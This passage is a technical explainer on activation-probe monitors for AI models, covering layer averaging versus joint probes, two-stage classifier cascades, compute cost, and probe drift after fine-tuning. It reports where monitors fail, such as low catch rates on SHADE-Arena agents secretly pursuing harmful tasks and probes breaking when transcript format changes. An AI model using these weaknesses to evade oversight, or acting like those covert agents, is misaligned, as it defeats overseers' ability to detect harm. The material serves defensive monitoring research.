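The simpler way is to train a separate probe on each layer and average the probabilities they give:

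p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

The average includes a layer only if its probe's training loss is below 0.6. A probe that always answers "50%" has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so this rule removes only layers whose probes learned almost nothing. It removed none, because the highest loss at any layer was 0.51.

Averaging probe scores across layers works well if the layers contain the same signal and make different errors, but it can dilute a signal that only a few layers contain. Suppose that each of six probes produces a score with independent noise of standard deviation 1. At one layer, the average score for lies is 2 higher than for honest answers, and at the other five there is no difference. The good layer alone has an AUROC of 0.92. Averaging all six scores divides the difference by 6 but the noise only by √6, so the AUROC falls to 0.72. In this example, at least three of the six layers must contain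 the signal before the average beats a single good layer. If the layers' errors are positively correlated, as they probably are in practice, averaging reduces the noise less and even more layers must contain the signal.

The loss rule offers some protection because it would remove a layer with no signal. But it uses training data, so a layer where the probe has learned a shortcut would still pass. Applying the rule to the selection set would be a stricter test.

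The other way is to join the layers' activations and train one probe on all of them. A linear version computes

score = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + wₖ·xₖ + b

where x₁ to xₖ are the activations at the different layers. Training can then give a useless layer little or no weight. The probe can also subtract one layer from another. If w₂ = −w₁, for example, the two terms add up to w₂·(x₂ − x₁), which depends only on what the model added to the residual stream between those layers. The price is a larger number of weights, which makes overfitting easier. Joining all 32 layers of a model with activations of 4,096 numbers takes 131,072 weights.

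Hollinsworth and colleagues' EFC probe, a joint probe, combines the six layers at every token, compresses the result to 64 numbers, and classifies the text from the average of these numbers and how they vary together across tokens. Their axial probe, also joint, is a small transformer that attends across tokens and across layers in turn. On held-out FIBS examples, the separate linear probes for Qwen3.5-397B had an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.997 for the EFC probe and 0.998 for the axial probe.

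This comparison exaggerates the benefit of combining layers. The figure of 0.925 is an average over six layers, so the best single layer probably did better. The joint probes also read every token of the last exchange, while each linear probe reads only one. EFC has about 3.2 million parameters and axial has 7.3 million, while the six linear probes together have fewer than 25,000.

A harder test used SHADE-Arena, in which an agent does an ordinary task for a user while secretly pursuing a harmful one included in its instructions. For each probe, the table shows the share of steps caught after the secret task began, with 1% of harmless steps also flagged. The column for small networks covers probes with one hidden layer.

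| Model | Linear probes, averaged | Small networks, averaged | EFC | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7% | 23.2% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1% | 28.6% | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 39.2% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 30.5% | 64.5% | 61.2% |

Joint probes did better than averaged linear probes on held-out FIBS examples in both Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra. They also caught almost four times as many steps in Kimi K3, but clearly fewer in Nemotron-3 Ultra. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend joint probes because they do better in some settings, such as Kimi K3. The Nemotron-3 results are a reason to compare them with a simple average and a good single layer.

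### Probes as a first filter

A probe need not make the final decision. In a two-stage monitor, a cheap probe screens everything and passes some inputs to a more expensive classifier. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the fraction of inputs that reaches the second, the average cost is

C = C₁ + f × C₂

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this design on requests for help with biological weapons. By their illustrative figures, a linear probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the model it monitors. If the probe passes 5% of inputs to a classifier as large as that model, the two stages together use 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the model's compute. With the moving-average probe as the first stage, the monitor used less than a tenth of the large classifier's compute without significantly reducing accuracy. The exact layer seems to have mattered little, since probe quality in their early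 experiments stayed high up until the final layer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system that also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It checks the model's replies as well as the user's requests. In an intermediate version, a small language model screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a larger one, and the screening used about 77% of the compute. The final version screens with a linear probe instead. According to Kramár and colleagues, the probe reads every layer of the model.

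The probe must score an exchange while the model is still writing, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. The researchers therefore average the probe's output over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that one odd token cannot make an exchange look harmful. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's because the two seem to pick up different signals.

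When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier system. It cost less than a fortieth as much as checking everything with one large classifier, and an eighth as much as the version without probes. Making the screening free would explain only part of that eightfold saving, because removing 77% of the cost reduces it by a factor of 1/0.23, or about 4.3. The rest must come from other changes, such as sending less traffic to the second stage.

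In Anthropic's designs, the second stage checks only the inputs that the probe flags, so it cannot correct the probe's misses. The best layer for such a filter is the one that catches the most harmful inputs when the probe is allowed to flag 5 or 10% of harmless traffic. That layer may differ from the one that does best at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Other systems use the expensive classifier only when the probe is unsure. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide when its score is above a high threshold or below a low one, and send everything in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Error was lowest when they sent about 8% of requests to Gemini. Even at about a fiftieth of the cost of Gemini alone, the combination made fewer errors, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. For uncertain cases, McKenzie and colleagues average the probe's score with a second model's. This helped even when the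 second model, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, was less accurate than the probe.

### What a score costs and when it is ready

Linear probes take so little compute that saving it is no reason to read one layer instead of many. A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each of an activation's 4,096 numbers, or about 8,000 operations per token. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token. One probe therefore adds about one part in two million to the model's compute, and a probe on each of 32 layers adds less than 0.002%.

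Storing activations to train a probe takes a lot of disk space, especially if the probe reads many layers. If each layer produces 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, a million-token prompt takes about 8 gigabytes for one layer and 262 gigabytes for 32. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when the probe reads one layer, because this makes it faster to try new designs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, whose probe reads many layers, recommend generating activations during training instead of storing them.

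An appended question takes much more compute than a linear probe. Running the whole model on each extra token takes as many operations as scoring about two million tokens with the probe. In Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' illustrative figures, the overhead is 3% with an appended question and 0.1% without.

A probe can give its score as soon as the model has computed the deepest layer the probe reads. A probe at layer 12 of 32 can score a prompt after 37.5% of the layers, while one that combines layers up to 90% of the depth has to wait until that point. If the layer-12 probe blocks the prompt immediately, the system saves the other 62.5% of the computation, but the total saving is small because a monitor should block very few prompts. While the model writes a reply, even a probe on the last layer can finish before the next token appears, so reading an earlier layer saves only a fraction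 of one token's processing time. The difference may be noticeable with a very long prompt.

### After fine-tuning or a model update

A probe's weights describe a direction in one particular model's activations. Fine-tuning usually uses a loss that depends only on the model's output, so the direction that represents a property may change, and so may the layer where the property is most readable. If the model is replaced with one whose activation vectors have a different length, the old probe cannot run. Even models from one family can have quite different best layers, as the four sizes of Gemma 3 did for deception.

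Changing the format of the text can break a probe. When Hollinsworth and colleagues left Nemotron-3 Nano's earlier reasoning in the transcript instead of removing it, every probe's AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.17, to between 0.47 and 0.60. In the much larger Nemotron-3 Ultra, the same change shifted AUROC by less than 0.02.

A new sweep takes fairly little work because the labelled examples already exist and running the model on them once produces the activations at every layer. The training settings may carry over too. In seven of eight cases, the settings that Hollinsworth and colleagues chose on Qwen3.5-397B were the best or second best on another model.

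Running the old probe on the updated model is a useful first check, but it cannot replace the sweep, because another layer may now work better even if the old probe still works. The check should measure the false-positive rate at the old threshold as well as the AUROC. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same but the monitor flags many more harmless inputs.
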